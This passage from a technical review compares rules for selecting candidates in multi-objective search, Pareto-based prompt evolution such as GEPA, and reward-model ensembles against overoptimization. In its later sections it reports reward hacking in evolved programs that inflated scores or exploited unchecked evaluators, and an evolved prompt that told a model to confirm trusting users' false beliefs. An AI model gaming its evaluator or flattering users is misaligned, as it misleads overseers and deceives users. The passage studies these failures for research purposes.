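Alpha-dominance removes every candidate that ordinary dominance would remove, so its optimal solutions are always a subset of the Pareto-optimal ones. Ikeda and colleagues consider the loss of the extremes a benefit, since people may not choose extreme solutions anyway. The main drawback is that the designer has to set the rates. Three objectives need six rates, and changing the units of any score changes what the rates mean.

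### Epsilon-dominance

Epsilon-dominance allows one solution to dominate another despite small losses, without requiring gains elsewhere. Wang and colleagues give a version for minimization. When higher scores are better, A epsilon-dominates B if fᵢ(A) + εᵢ ≥ fᵢ(B) for every i, with strict inequality for at least one. If every εᵢ equals ε, A can score up to ε lower than B on every objective and still epsilon-dominate it.

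On the four replies, a uniform tolerance removes the wrong candidate first. Q is 0.1 behind P on correctness and on clarity, so a tolerance of 0.1 lets Q remove P. Q is 0.3 behind R, the bare guess, on brevity, so R survives until the tolerance reaches 0.3. Only Q's largest shortfall counts, however far it leads R on the other objectives. A uniform tolerance therefore works well on specialists that lead by a tiny margin, such as the point (0.000001, 0.000001, 100) in a minimization problem, but badly on those that lead by a wide margin. It also removes good candidates that are merely similar to other good ones.

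| Setting, the same for all objectives | Survivors under alpha-dominance | Survivors under epsilon-dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | P, Q, R | Q, R |
| 0.2 | P, Q, R | Q, R |
| 0.3 | P, Q | none |
| 0.5 | Q | none |

At 0.3, epsilon-dominance removes every solution, because P and Q now remove each other. Even at 0.2, the rambling solution S epsilon-dominates P, even though P beats S on all three objectives. In *Obtaining Better Non-Dominated Sets Using Volume Dominance*, Le and Landa-Silva say the main difference between the two rules is that epsilon-dominance, unlike alpha-dominance, can rank a solution above one that Pareto-dominates it.

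*On Generalized Dominance Structures for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) shows that the number of candidates that survive can depend on how closely they are spaced. On a straight front with a tolerance of 0.1, ten candidates spaced 1/9 apart all survive. With twenty candidates spaced 1/19 apart, each has a neighbour close enough to remove it, so none survive.

A common fix divides the score space into boxes with sides of length ε and applies ordinary dominance to the boxes. If two candidates share a box, the one nearer the box's best corner wins. This prevents mutual elimination, but it can protect specialists again. If the boxes are 0.3 wide and start from zero, R's brevity score falls in a higher box than anyone else's, so no other candidate dominates R, just as under ordinary dominance.

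### Changing the scores before comparing them

The modified version of NSGA-II keeps ordinary dominance and changes the scores it compares. Wang and colleagues give the formula, which replaces each objective with a mixture of itself and the average of all m objectives:

uᵢ = (1 − a) fᵢ + (a/m)(f₁ + … + fₘ), with a between 0 and 1.

R's average is 0.47, so its brevity score falls as a rises. Q's average is 0.73, so its brevity score rises slightly. The two scores are equal when a is about 0.53, and Q dominates R from there on. P survives until a reaches 0.75.

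This is algebraically the same test as alpha-dominance with every rate equal to a / (m(1 − a) + a). Its advantage is that a programmer can add it to an existing algorithm in one line. But for a fixed value of a, the exchange rate falls as objectives are added. With a = 0.1, the setting that Wang and colleagues used, the rate is 1/28 for three objectives and 1/91 for ten, both too low to remove R.

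### Decomposition with a penalty

Decomposition algorithms choose a set of directions in score space and look for the best candidate in each. MOEA/D-PBI, one of the algorithms that Wang and colleagues tested, minimizes

d₁ + θ·d₂.

d₁ is the candidate's distance from the ideal point, measured along the chosen direction, and d₂ is its distance from the line through the ideal point in that direction. The penalty θ controls how strongly the algorithm prefers candidates close to the line.

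For the four replies, the objectives to minimize can be the shortfalls from a perfect score of 1, which for R are 0.9, 0.7 and 0. With θ = 5 and a direction that weighs all three shortfalls equally, Q scores 0.87, S 2.28, P 2.39 and R 4.27. R comes last, as it should. But S ranks ahead of P, even though P dominates S, because S's shortfalls are more even and so incur a smaller penalty.

If another direction points straight at R, R has no penalty and scores 1.14, while Q scores 1.95. The algorithm then keeps R until it finds something better in that direction. A direction near the edge of the front can therefore preserve a useless specialist, so the designer has to choose the directions as well as the penalty.

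### Selection by hypervolume contribution

Hypervolume, the volume of score space that a set of candidates dominates, can also guide selection. With three objectives and a reference point of (0, 0, 0), each reply dominates a box whose sides are its scores. A reply's contribution is the part of its box that no other reply's box covers. The SMS-EMOA algorithm compares these contributions to select which candidates to keep.

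P contributes 0.064, Q 0.159, R 0.009 and S nothing. R's contribution is small because its extra 0.3 of brevity is multiplied by its correctness of 0.1 and its clarity of 0.3. If only two replies can be kept, this rule keeps P and Q, whereas NSGA-II's crowding distance keeps P and R.

The result depends on the reference point. If it moves to (−2, −2, −2), R's low scores reduce its contribution much less, and that contribution rises to 1.449. P then contributes 1.344 and Q only 0.819, so Q is removed first. Lopes, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *An EXplainable Approach to Dominance Move (X-DoM) for Multi- and Many-Objective Optimization*, describe hypervolume as highly sensitive to this choice and computationally demanding.

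Le and Landa-Silva's volume dominance is a similar method that takes less computation and compares two candidates at a time. If neither Pareto-dominates the other, the one with the larger box wins when the difference between the boxes' volumes, divided by the volume they share, exceeds a threshold. With the reference point at zero, that ratio is 0.46 for Q against P and about 17 for Q against R, so a threshold of 1 would remove the bare guess and keep the full solution.

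The thresholds in their experiments, from 0.05 to 0.30, would remove both. The experiments used a knapsack problem with 750 items and four objectives. With one of the three algorithms they tried, low thresholds reduced the hypervolume of the results, especially in longer runs, while higher thresholds did about as well as ordinary dominance. They did not count dominance-resistant solutions, so the results are weak evidence about how well the rule removes them.

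### A direct comparison

Wang and colleagues compared five remedies with plain NSGA-II on four test problems, mDTLZ1 to mDTLZ4. Each problem has three objectives to minimize and three boundaries where dominance-resistant solutions collect. Every algorithm ran 30 times on each problem, with a population of 190 and 100,000 evaluations. Besides the algorithms already described, the comparison included ε-MOEA, which uses epsilon-dominance, and MOEA/D-Gen, a decomposition algorithm that adds a small share of all the objectives to each one.

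| Mean hypervolume (higher is better) | mDTLZ1 | mDTLZ2 | mDTLZ3 | mDTLZ4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 0.005 | 0.465 | 0.004 | 0.441 |
| MOEA/D-PBI | 0.204 | 0.541 | 0.539 | 0.392 |
| MOEA/D-Gen | 0.205 | 0.526 | 0.532 | 0.447 |
| ε-MOEA | 0.190 | 0.522 | 0.535 | 0.533 |
| Modified NSGA-II | 0.221 | 0.538 | 0.544 | 0.524 |
| SMS-EMOA | 0.226 | 0.554 | 0.554 | 0.553 |

On mDTLZ1 and mDTLZ3, NSGA-II almost completely failed and every remedy worked. NSGA-II did much better on the other two problems, so the remedies had less to fix. The paper concludes that all five remedies significantly outperform NSGA-II on all four problems, but its figures show that on mDTLZ4, MOEA/D-PBI has a lower mean hypervolume than NSGA-II and varies widely between runs. SMS-EMOA had the highest hypervolume on all four problems, though it also selects for hypervolume. It also came first on a separate measure,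 the average distance from points on the true front to the nearest solution found.

### Losing good solutions at the edge

The same team then tested how the remedies affect extreme solutions worth keeping. They used the earlier two-objective problem with fourth roots, where optimal solutions near either end of the front gain a little on one objective and lose a lot on the other, which the remedies penalize. Wang and colleagues call such fronts extremely convex.

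The modified NSGA-II, ε-MOEA and both decomposition algorithms found only solutions around the centre of the front. Plain NSGA-II and SMS-EMOA reached the ends. The paper reports one run per algorithm because repeated runs looked very similar.

The exchange rate explains the loss for the modified NSGA-II. With two objectives and a = 0.1, the rate is 1/19, so only solutions where neither quantity exceeds about 0.28 remain optimal, although the front extends to 1. This setting cuts off most of the front's range, even though it is too mild to remove R from the four replies.

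Wang and colleagues mention satellite mission planning and software engineering as applications where preserving solutions at the edge is important. A specialist in brevity may likewise suit a user who already knows how to solve the problem and only wants the answer.

Another test problem, MOP-CH, combines an extremely convex front with boundaries of resistant solutions. With three objectives, all five remedies had a hypervolume between 1.05 and 1.12, while NSGA-II scored 0.006. The gaps between the remedies widened with more objectives. With five, MOEA/D-PBI scored 0.648, ε-MOEA 0.190 and the modified NSGA-II 0.159. With eight, ε-MOEA and NSGA-II both scored zero. The team did not run SMS-EMOA on more than three objectives because computing the hypervolume contributions would have taken too long.

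They also varied each algorithm's main setting on the three-objective version:

| Algorithm | Values tried | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| MOEA/D-PBI | θ = 2, 10, 15 | Higher values kept more of the edge and more resistant solutions |
| MOEA/D-Gen | ρ (the share of the other objectives) = 0.05, 0.005, 0.0001 | Lower values spread the solutions more widely, but resistant solutions remained at every value |
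| ε-MOEA | ε = 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | Higher values removed resistant solutions, left fewer solutions overall and lost the edge |
| Modified NSGA-II | a = 0.001, 0.01, 0.2 | Very low values let resistant solutions in, and high values left only the centre |
| SMS-EMOA | Reference point 3, 5 or 10 beyond the worst scores | A nearer point favoured the centre and a farther one the edge, with 5 the best |

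For the first four algorithms, no setting both removed the resistant solutions and kept the whole edge. SMS-EMOA avoided this trade-off, but spread its solutions evenly only when the reference point was well chosen. These results show that a designer can't choose a setting safely without some idea of the front's shape. Because the test problem was designed to be difficult, they aren't evidence of how often the trade-off arises in practice.

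### Newer algorithms

Tests by Zheng and colleagues in 2025 suggest that newer versions of these remedies have the same weakness. They tested MultiGPO (which uses a relative of alpha-dominance), MOEA/D-Gen, and IMOEA-ARP (which selects by hypervolume and adapts its reference point during the run). One problem had a convex front broken into a middle part and three separate outer parts. In the second-worst of 30 runs, MultiGPO missed one outer part entirely and kept many resistant solutions, MOEA/D-Gen missed two, and IMOEA-ARP missed all three.

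Their comparison of six algorithms on 16 problems gives some guidance on which to choose. Of the 11 problems with an unbroken front, IMOEA-ARP did best on six and MultiGPO on five. MultiGPO did best on all three problems where the resistant boundaries were both very long and wide. On one of these, MultiGPO's average distance from the front was 0.11, compared with 0.25 for IMOEA-ARP and 237 for the worst algorithm.

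RVEA-iGNG performed best on four of the five problems with a broken front, and PREA performed best on the other. Both had done poorly on the long boundaries. They covered the separate parts of the front well but kept some resistant solutions. A designer who expects useful solutions in isolated regions may prefer to keep those extra candidates and remove the bad ones by hand. All 16 problems had three objectives, so the ranking may not hold with more objectives.

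### What these rules do with false scores

All of these rules take the scores as given. They remove a candidate with a false score only if it does badly enough on something else. For example, the muddled derivation that passed for a proof, with scores of (0.95, 0.3, 0.2), survives ordinary dominance, but P removes it under alpha-dominance at 1/9 because P is only 0.05 behind on correctness and leads by 0.7 in total on clarity and brevity.

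The reply that fools the grader on clarity as well scores (0.95, 0.85, 0.5), and neither P, Q nor R can remove it at any alpha between 0 and 1. Once alpha reaches 2/3, its inflated scores for correctness and clarity outweigh its lower brevity, and it removes the honest compact solution Q. Selection by hypervolume also favours it: with the reference point at zero, it adds about 0.124 to the hypervolume beside Q and R, more than either of them adds. When one score can compensate for another, an error in one score can also offset a real weakness elsewhere.

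## When to keep specialists as parents

The rules that prune the front treat every candidate as a possible final answer. In an evolutionary search, a candidate is also a possible parent, and a poor answer may contain a part that better answers lack. A program that crashes on most inputs is useless to its users, but if it handles empty lists correctly, a stronger program may need that code. The best evidence that such candidates matter comes from genetic programming, which evolves computer programs.

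### Lexicase selection

Genetic programming scores each program on many test cases. A common way to choose parents is tournament selection, which draws a few programs at random and picks the one with the lowest total error. Lexicase selection never computes a total. Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2019), in *Lexicase Selection of Specialists*, describe how it chooses one parent:

1. Start with the whole population and put the test cases in random order.
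2. Keep only the programs with the lowest error on the first case.
3. If several remain, keep those with the lowest error on the next case, and continue in this way.
4. Stop when one program is left, or choose at random among those still tied after the last case.

Lexicase selection puts the test cases in a new random order each time it chooses a parent. In the paper's example, programs have to compute x₁² − x₂ on three test cases. A generalist has errors of 7, 12 and 8.5. A specialist has errors of 103, 1,000,000 (a penalty for failing to run) and 0.01. The specialist's total error is about 36,000 times as large, so it would lose every tournament against the generalist. Under lexicase selection, it beats the generalist whenever the third case comes first, which is one time in three.

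The same procedure works on the four replies if each objective counts as a test case. P, the full solution, wins when correctness or clarity comes first, and R, the bare guess, wins when brevity does. Lexicase selection therefore chooses R as a parent a third of the time and never chooses the compact solution Q, which is second on everything. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (Ding, Pantridge and Spector, 2023) restates the theorem behind this result: lexicase selects only non-dominated candidates that have the best score on at least one case. This favours specialists even more than ordinary Pareto comparison, which also keeps Q. A variant for continuous scores, epsilon-lexicase, keeps every candidate within a small tolerance of the best. With a tolerance of 0.1, it selects Q instead of P two thirds of the time, but it still selects R the other third.

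### Filtering out the specialists

An earlier run had suggested to Helmuth and colleagues that specialists might be important. The task was to write a program that replaces spaces with newlines. The first successful generation contained 45 different solutions, all with the same parent. By total error, that parent was in the worst quarter of its generation, and its own parent was nearly the worst in its generation. A tournament of seven picks a program from the worst quarter only if all seven entrants come from it, which happens about once in 16,000 tournaments.

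Helmuth and colleagues tested the idea on eight problems from introductory programming textbooks, with a population of 1,000. Before each round of selection, they ranked the programs by total error and allowed only the best to become parents, varying the share that passed from 10% to 100%. As that share shrank, lexicase selection found significantly fewer solutions on all eight problems, while tournament selection showed no such relation on any of them.

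Without the filter, lexicase took 7.9% of its parents from the worse half of the population, and tournament selection took 3.3%. A mild filter therefore removes few programs that a tournament would have chosen. The harshest filter removes programs that would win about 48% of tournaments, yet it significantly changed the success of tournament selection on only one problem. Lexicase is thus unlikely to have done worse merely because it had fewer parents to choose from. But the statistical test fits one trend across all the filter settings, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from excluding the very worst programs.

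It is less clear why specialists help. Tighter filters reduced behavioural variety in the population on seven problems, which would make the search less likely to find something new. On the eighth, variety increased, but lexicase still found fewer solutions. A solution must pass every test, which makes it a generalist, and Helmuth and colleagues leave open how specialists produce one. They also point out that programs can branch to handle different inputs differently. This may make specialists more useful in programming than in other domains.

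### Pareto selection of prompts

Like programs, prompts can contain separate instructions for different kinds of question. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), short for Genetic-Pareto, applies Pareto selection literally to a population of prompts. It evolves the instructions given to a language model and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For ordinary RLHF, the lessons about parents are again only an analogy.

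GEPA treats each validation example as a separate objective, so 100 examples make 100 objectives. With that many, dominance alone would eliminate very few prompts, but GEPA also requires a parent to have the highest score so far, alone or tied, on at least one example. A prompt without a top score is excluded even if no other prompt dominates it. Among the prompts that qualify, GEPA removes any that another dominates, then samples a parent from the rest with probability proportional to the number of examples on which it has the top score. For the four replies, this gives P a probability of two thirds and R one third, the same as lexicase selection. Ding and colleagues use a similar count of the cases on which each candidate leads as a fast approximation to lexicase.

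GEPA runs the chosen parent on a small batch of training examples. A language model reads the transcripts and the evaluator's feedback, then rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt scores higher than its parent on the batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on the full validation set. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

Agrawal and colleagues compared this way of choosing parents with greedy selection, which always rewrites the prompt with the best average score, and beam search, which rewrites prompts from the best four. They tested all three on four tasks, using the small open model Qwen3 8B.

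| Test score | HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | IFBench (following instructions) | HoVer (checking claims) | PUPA (protecting private data) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 42.33 | 36.90 | 35.33 | 80.82 | 48.84 |
| Greedy | 58.33 | 30.44 | 45.33 | 85.45 | 54.89 |
| Beam search | 57.33 | 36.39 | 41.00 | 81.08 | 53.95 |
| GEPA | 62.33 | 38.61 | 52.33 | 91.85 | 61.28 |

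GEPA's average gain of 12.44 points is about twice the greedy method's 6.05, and GEPA did best on every task. In the paper's search tree for greedy selection, the method found one good strategy early and used the rest of its budget trying to improve it, without success. The comparison supports keeping a varied set of parents. It is weaker evidence for keeping extreme specialists, because it doesn't include a rule that keeps variety but excludes prompts with a very poor average, as the 2019 filter did.

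Two later methods keep GEPA's rule for choosing parents. One of them, *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026), changes the examples that guide the rewriting, replacing at most one in each batch of three with an example that targets a known weakness of the parent. In the main comparisons, this raised the average final validation score on each of the six benchmarks, for example from 42.47 to 44.93 on HoVer. In two further studies of one benchmark, AdaGEPA led early in the search, but the lead had disappeared by the end.

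Their records also show how often GEPA-style searches admit prompts that are worse overall than their parents. Of 458 new prompts admitted for beating their parents on a batch of three examples, only 233 also beat them on the full validation set, while 171 did worse. Any of those 171 can still be selected as a parent if it scores highest on some example.

*Adaptive-GEPA* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evolves a library of specialist programs together with a router that sends each request to one of them. The search compares entire libraries. A library can become a parent only if it has the best score on at least one validation request, and the library with the highest average is the final result. On a mixture of four kinds of task, the final library scored 70.6 with Qwen3 8B, compared with 62.5 for a single evolved program. Four programs optimized separately, with each request labelled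 by task, scored 73.0. The comparison used one random seed, and the researchers saw periodic test results during development. With GPT-4.1, the library's lead over the single program shrank to 1.7 points.

### Choosing a parent and choosing a result

GEPA lets a candidate be a parent if it is best on at least one example, but it chooses the final result by average score alone. On the four replies, with equal weights, R could be a parent but would never be the result, because its average is the lowest. The result would be Q, even though Q could never be a parent. A designer can likewise let specialists be parents throughout the search and apply a strict rule, such as alpha-dominance or a minimum score, only when choosing the result.

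*ParetoSaddler* (2026) makes this separation explicit. It optimizes an AI agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools and code around the model, for both quality and cost. It keeps every harness that reached its development tests for further search, including those outside the current Pareto set. A separate preference then determines whether to deploy the harness with the best weighted score, the best harness that meets a constraint, or the whole Pareto set. Deploying the whole set passes the specialists on to the user, who must then choose among them.

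Returning specialists makes sense when something can match each one to the right job. In Adaptive-GEPA, the router does this. *optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends GEPA to other kinds of text, including program code, and offers a mode that returns the best candidate for each task. When the tasks are different operations on a graphics chip, the user wants the fastest program for each operation, even if it speeds up only that one. A single prompt that has to answer every request will also be used on the requests it handles badly.

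Every attempt to improve a specialist also uses budget that could have gone to a stronger candidate. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether current scores identify the best parents. They made four pools of four evolved agents and used the same procedure to produce three modified versions of each agent. The highest-scoring agent's offspring did not improve most on their parent in any of the pools. Measuring improvement over the parent puts strong agents at a disadvantage, because their offspring have less room to improve and any luck that raised the parent's score makes the improvement look smaller. The result supports giving weaker agents some chance to breed, but it doesn't show that their offspring end up best.

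The same study measured how often three existing selection rules, including GEPA's, would pick the parent whose offspring improved most. On average, they did so 56% to 60% of the time on coding tasks but only 9% to 18% on banking tasks, worse than the 25% expected from a random choice. The study also tested a stricter rule for admitting new agents, which required a higher average and limited losses on individual tasks. It kept the best candidate in 6 of 16 pools, compared with 15 under the original rules. Removing candidates as they enter the pool can therefore lose the best one, even when the final choice is strict.

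### When a parent's score is false

The argument for keeping specialists assumes that their best scores reflect real ability. Suppose one of 50 validation examples has a loophole and only one prompt exploits it. If every other example also has a single leader, GEPA and lexicase selection each choose the exploiting prompt as a parent 2% of the time, however badly it does elsewhere. Greedy selection would not choose it, because the exploit adds only 0.02 to its average.

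A loophole that works on every example is a danger under any of these rules, because it raises the average too. Even a narrow exploit can reach the final result if rewriting adds it to a strong prompt, where the extra 0.02 may be enough to beat a prompt with a similar average. Choosing the result by its average on the same examples does not correct for this, which is one reason to test on held-out examples.

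Few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure gaming in prompt or program evolution, and none of the cases below compares Pareto selection with another rule on a flawed test. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) gives the clearest counts. Its system evolved programs that pack 26 circles into a square, scored them only by the sum of the radii, and chose parents mainly from the top fifth. A second AI agent inspected each program and barred those it suspected of cheating from becoming parents. It flagged about 17% of programs in one set-up and 8% in another when the stronger of two models wrote them, but none when the weaker model did.

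Without inspection, the stronger model's runs reported scores above 10 billion, although the best genuine packings score about 2.636. The paper concludes that inspection improved the search, but the final scores don't support this. After the team discarded impossible scores, the best packing found without inspection was as good as the best found with it in one set-up and slightly better in the other. Inspection also used part of a fixed budget, and each condition had only two runs. Cheating parents may therefore have done less damage than the rates suggest, at least where the false scores were absurd enough to discard automatically.

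*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a less obvious failure in programs evolved to decide which stored data a language model should keep when memory is limited. Two of four runs scored 95.6, the same as with no limit, because their programs kept everything and the evaluator did not check how much they kept. The researchers added the check, corrected the missing step in both programs and tested them again. In a later, longer run, they discarded the program from iteration 1,264 as another case of gaming and reported the one from iteration 1,073. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes reward hacking as a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve, Google's system for evolving programs, but gives no rate. One user reported that the system had invented a new type of list and changed what its length meant.

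For GEPA, the closest evidence concerns overfitting. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) used GEPA to tune an agent's prompt on 12 difficult computer tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, mostly lessons about particular tasks, and the success rate rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. When they added ten new tasks, the tuned agent solved 54.5% of all 22 tasks and the original agent solved 56.8%. These figures imply that the tuned agent solved about 35% of the new tasks and the original 50%, a difference of 1.5 tasks. All three researchers work for a company whose rival method won the comparison, and they did not test GEPA with a different selection rule.

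An advantage of evolved prompts over trained weights is that people can read them. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately exploitable rewards. One reward favoured agreeing with the false beliefs of trusting users. The resulting prompt instructed the model to look for signs of trust in the user's history and, if it found them, to confirm the user's suspicions. In all three tasks, most of the prompts that caused frequent gaming described the exploit openly. Deleting those instructions generally reduced the gaming and preserved useful advice, although in a few cases the remaining text still indirectly encouraged gaming.

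## Combining several reward models of the same quality: mean, minimum and variance penalty

A developer with five reward models for the same quality could treat their scores as five objectives and compare replies by Pareto dominance. A reply that got the highest score from one model by exploiting its errors would then always survive, just as the bare guess R survived on brevity alone. However, RLHF and best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and returns the one with the highest score, both need a single number for each reply. The developer therefore has to combine the five scores instead of using Pareto selection, and the rule for combining them determines whether a reply that exploits one model's errors wins.

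Three rules are common. For scores r₁ to r_k from k models, they are:

mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

minimum = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

variance penalty = mean − λ · variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. Suppose five models score four replies to the same prompt:

| Reply | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
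|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fools one model | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Fools all five | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Excellent, but one model misreads it | 2, 2, 2, 2, −1 | 1.4 | −1 | 1.26 |

The mean scores the false reply, which one reward model overrates, 0.2 above the honest reply. With a KL coefficient β of 0.1, this lead makes the optimal policy about 7.4 times as likely to produce the false reply as the honest one, if both start out equally likely. The minimum and the variance penalty both rank the honest reply higher.

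But the minimum also ranks the excellent reply last, because of one mistaken low score. The variance penalty ranks these three replies correctly when λ is between about 0.035 and 0.28. With a smaller λ the false reply beats the honest one, and with a larger λ the honest reply beats the excellent one. The range also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so λ must be halved to have the same effect.

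The reply that fools all five models wins under every rule. It also dominates the honest reply and the excellent one, so Pareto comparison would keep only the two false replies.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

The example assumes that a score of 1 represents the same quality in every model. But standard reward model training uses only the difference between a model's scores for the two replies in a pair, so adding any constant to all its scores for a prompt doesn't change its predictions. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that minimums and medians are meaningless if each model has a different constant.

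Suppose the fifth model's scores for this prompt are all 5 points lower. Its score is then the lowest for all four replies, so the minimum is always the fifth model's score. The honest reply's variance rises from 0 to 4, although the models agree about it as much as before. The mean drops by 1 for every reply, which leaves the ranking unchanged. To prevent such shifts, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

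### The three rules under heavy optimization

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) made the first systematic comparison of the three rules for language models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, called the gold model, labelled pairs of replies in place of human judges, and much smaller reward models learned from the labels. Each ensemble had five of these smaller models, trained on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds. In half of the experiments, the team mislabelled 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

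The main tests used reward models with 44 million parameters. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 replies per prompt, ensembles beat an average single model's final gold score by about 30% when the labels were clean and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. As n grew, the gold score never fell under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did fall under the mean when the labels were noisy.

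In further experiments with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced reward hacking but did not stop it by themselves. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

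Disagreement between members helps explain why the mean did worse. During PPO training on noisy labels, the variance between members grew to about 2.5 times its starting value under the mean, but rose by only about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. Training on the mean therefore moved the policy towards replies that some members overrated, like the one with scores of 6, 0, 0, 0, 0.

Most reasonable values of λ worked, and four members did about as well as five. But the experiment was easier than real training because the same gold model supplied the labels and scored the results, so a bias in the labels could not count as an error.

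### When the members learn the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues used preferences from real annotators and reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each copy saw. They then made five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from the same pretraining run against ensembles whose members came from different runs.

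The 25 models of a given size were almost equally accurate on held-out preferences but often disagreed about new replies. When the largest models chose the best of 16 summaries of a Reddit post, two models from the same pretraining run made the same choice 57% of the time, compared with 40% for two models from different runs.

The next table shows how often a summary chosen from 64 candidates beat one from the starting model, as scored by a larger T5 reward model. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average.

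| Rule | Members share a pretraining run | Members have different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

Separate pretraining raised the success rate by 1.5 to 2.7 points, while the choice of rule changed it by at most 1.7. The mean had the highest success rate in both columns. With the smallest reward models, the more cautious rules did slightly better than the mean on this task, which suggests that caution helps more when individual models are less reliable.

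Pretraining mattered more in reinforcement learning, where the policy moves further from its starting point. One experiment used the smallest reward models to train a dialogue assistant. Halving the KL penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025 reduced the larger model's average score from 1.03 to −0.35 for a single reward model, and from 1.50 to 0.04 for the mean of five models with shared pretraining. With separate pretraining, the score for the mean fell only from 1.75 to 1.22.

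Even in these ensembles, the members shared errors. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists. After a model was trained with an ensemble, about 50% of its answers did. Summaries trained for general quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual mistakes. In each case the members rewarded the same habit, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

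Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for replies similar to their training data but underestimate it for very different ones, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The evaluator can share this error. PaLM 2, a separate language model that had not seen the preference data, detected more reward hacking than the T5 evaluator trained on those data.

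### How many judges an ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why shared errors are so persistent. In the simplest version of their model, judge j's score is

true quality + c + uⱼ,

where c is an error that all the judges share and uⱼ is an error that judge j alone makes. (A judge here is either a reward model or a language model that grades replies.) If the errors are independent of each other and there are J judges,

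variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J.

Averaging the judges' scores reduces their individual errors but not the error they share. Disagreement, measured as the variance between judges, depends only on the individual errors, so the mean can be accurate even when the judges disagree strongly, and badly wrong even when they agree closely.

If all judges have equally large errors, and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, an ensemble of J judges is as accurate as

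J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.67. A hundred such judges count as 1.98, and no number of them can exceed 2.

This number also affects how much damage a search can do. Suppose best-of-K sampling picks the reply with the highest mean score from K candidates. Afrin and Shihab prove that, for errors with thin tails such as normally distributed ones, the chosen reply's score exceeds its true quality by at most

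√(2v · log K)

on average, where v is the variance of the mean's error and log is the natural logarithm. (This leaves out any constant that the judges add to every reply.) The loss of quality compared with the best candidate is at most twice as large.

If each judge's errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the other judges' errors, the upper limit on selection error for five judges and 32 candidates is 2.04. It is 2.63 for a single judge and 1.18 for five independent judges. With 1,024 candidates, the limit for the correlated judges rises only to 2.88, because selection error grows with the square root of log K. These limits apply to choosing among a finite set of candidates. They don't cover a policy that training moves toward replies on which the judges are systematically wrong.

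Tests with real reward models fit the theory fairly well. Afrin and Shihab combined four judges based on three families of language model and found that they counted as about 1.5 independent judges. With 32 candidates per prompt from one small language model, going from one judge to four reduced the average overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80, but the loss of quality only from 1.80 to 1.62. With a second language model, the overstatement fell from 1.27 to 0.69 and the loss from 1.72 to 1.45. An ensemble can make scores much more accurate without making the choice of reply much better.

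A second test compared aggregation rules on grade-school maths problems, using the answer key to determine which replies were correct. Five judges chose from 32 candidates for each of 120 problems. The minimum and the variance penalty each selected a correct answer for 13 problems (10.8%), the mean for 12 (10.0%), and the single judge that had done best on other data for 9 (7.5%). The reported losses imply that 44 problems had a correct candidate, so every method failed on most of the problems it could have got right.

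None of the differences from the mean was statistically reliable. The five-judge ensemble selected better replies than single judges by 2.8 percentage points, averaged over all possible choices of judge. The language model that wrote the candidates solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test provides little evidence about stronger models.

### Why one outside check is not enough

Judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share, however many judges there are. Five judges might each give a reply a 2 because its quality is 2, or because its quality is 0 and they all overrate it by 2. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Estimating shared error therefore requires an outside measure of quality or an additional assumption.

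An outside measure, such as a human rating, also has errors. Suppose a developer subtracts the human rating of a reply from each judge's score and treats the difference as that judge's error. If the person rated the reply 1 point too low, every judge's error comes out 1 point too high. Random mistakes in the human ratings therefore look the same as errors the judges share.

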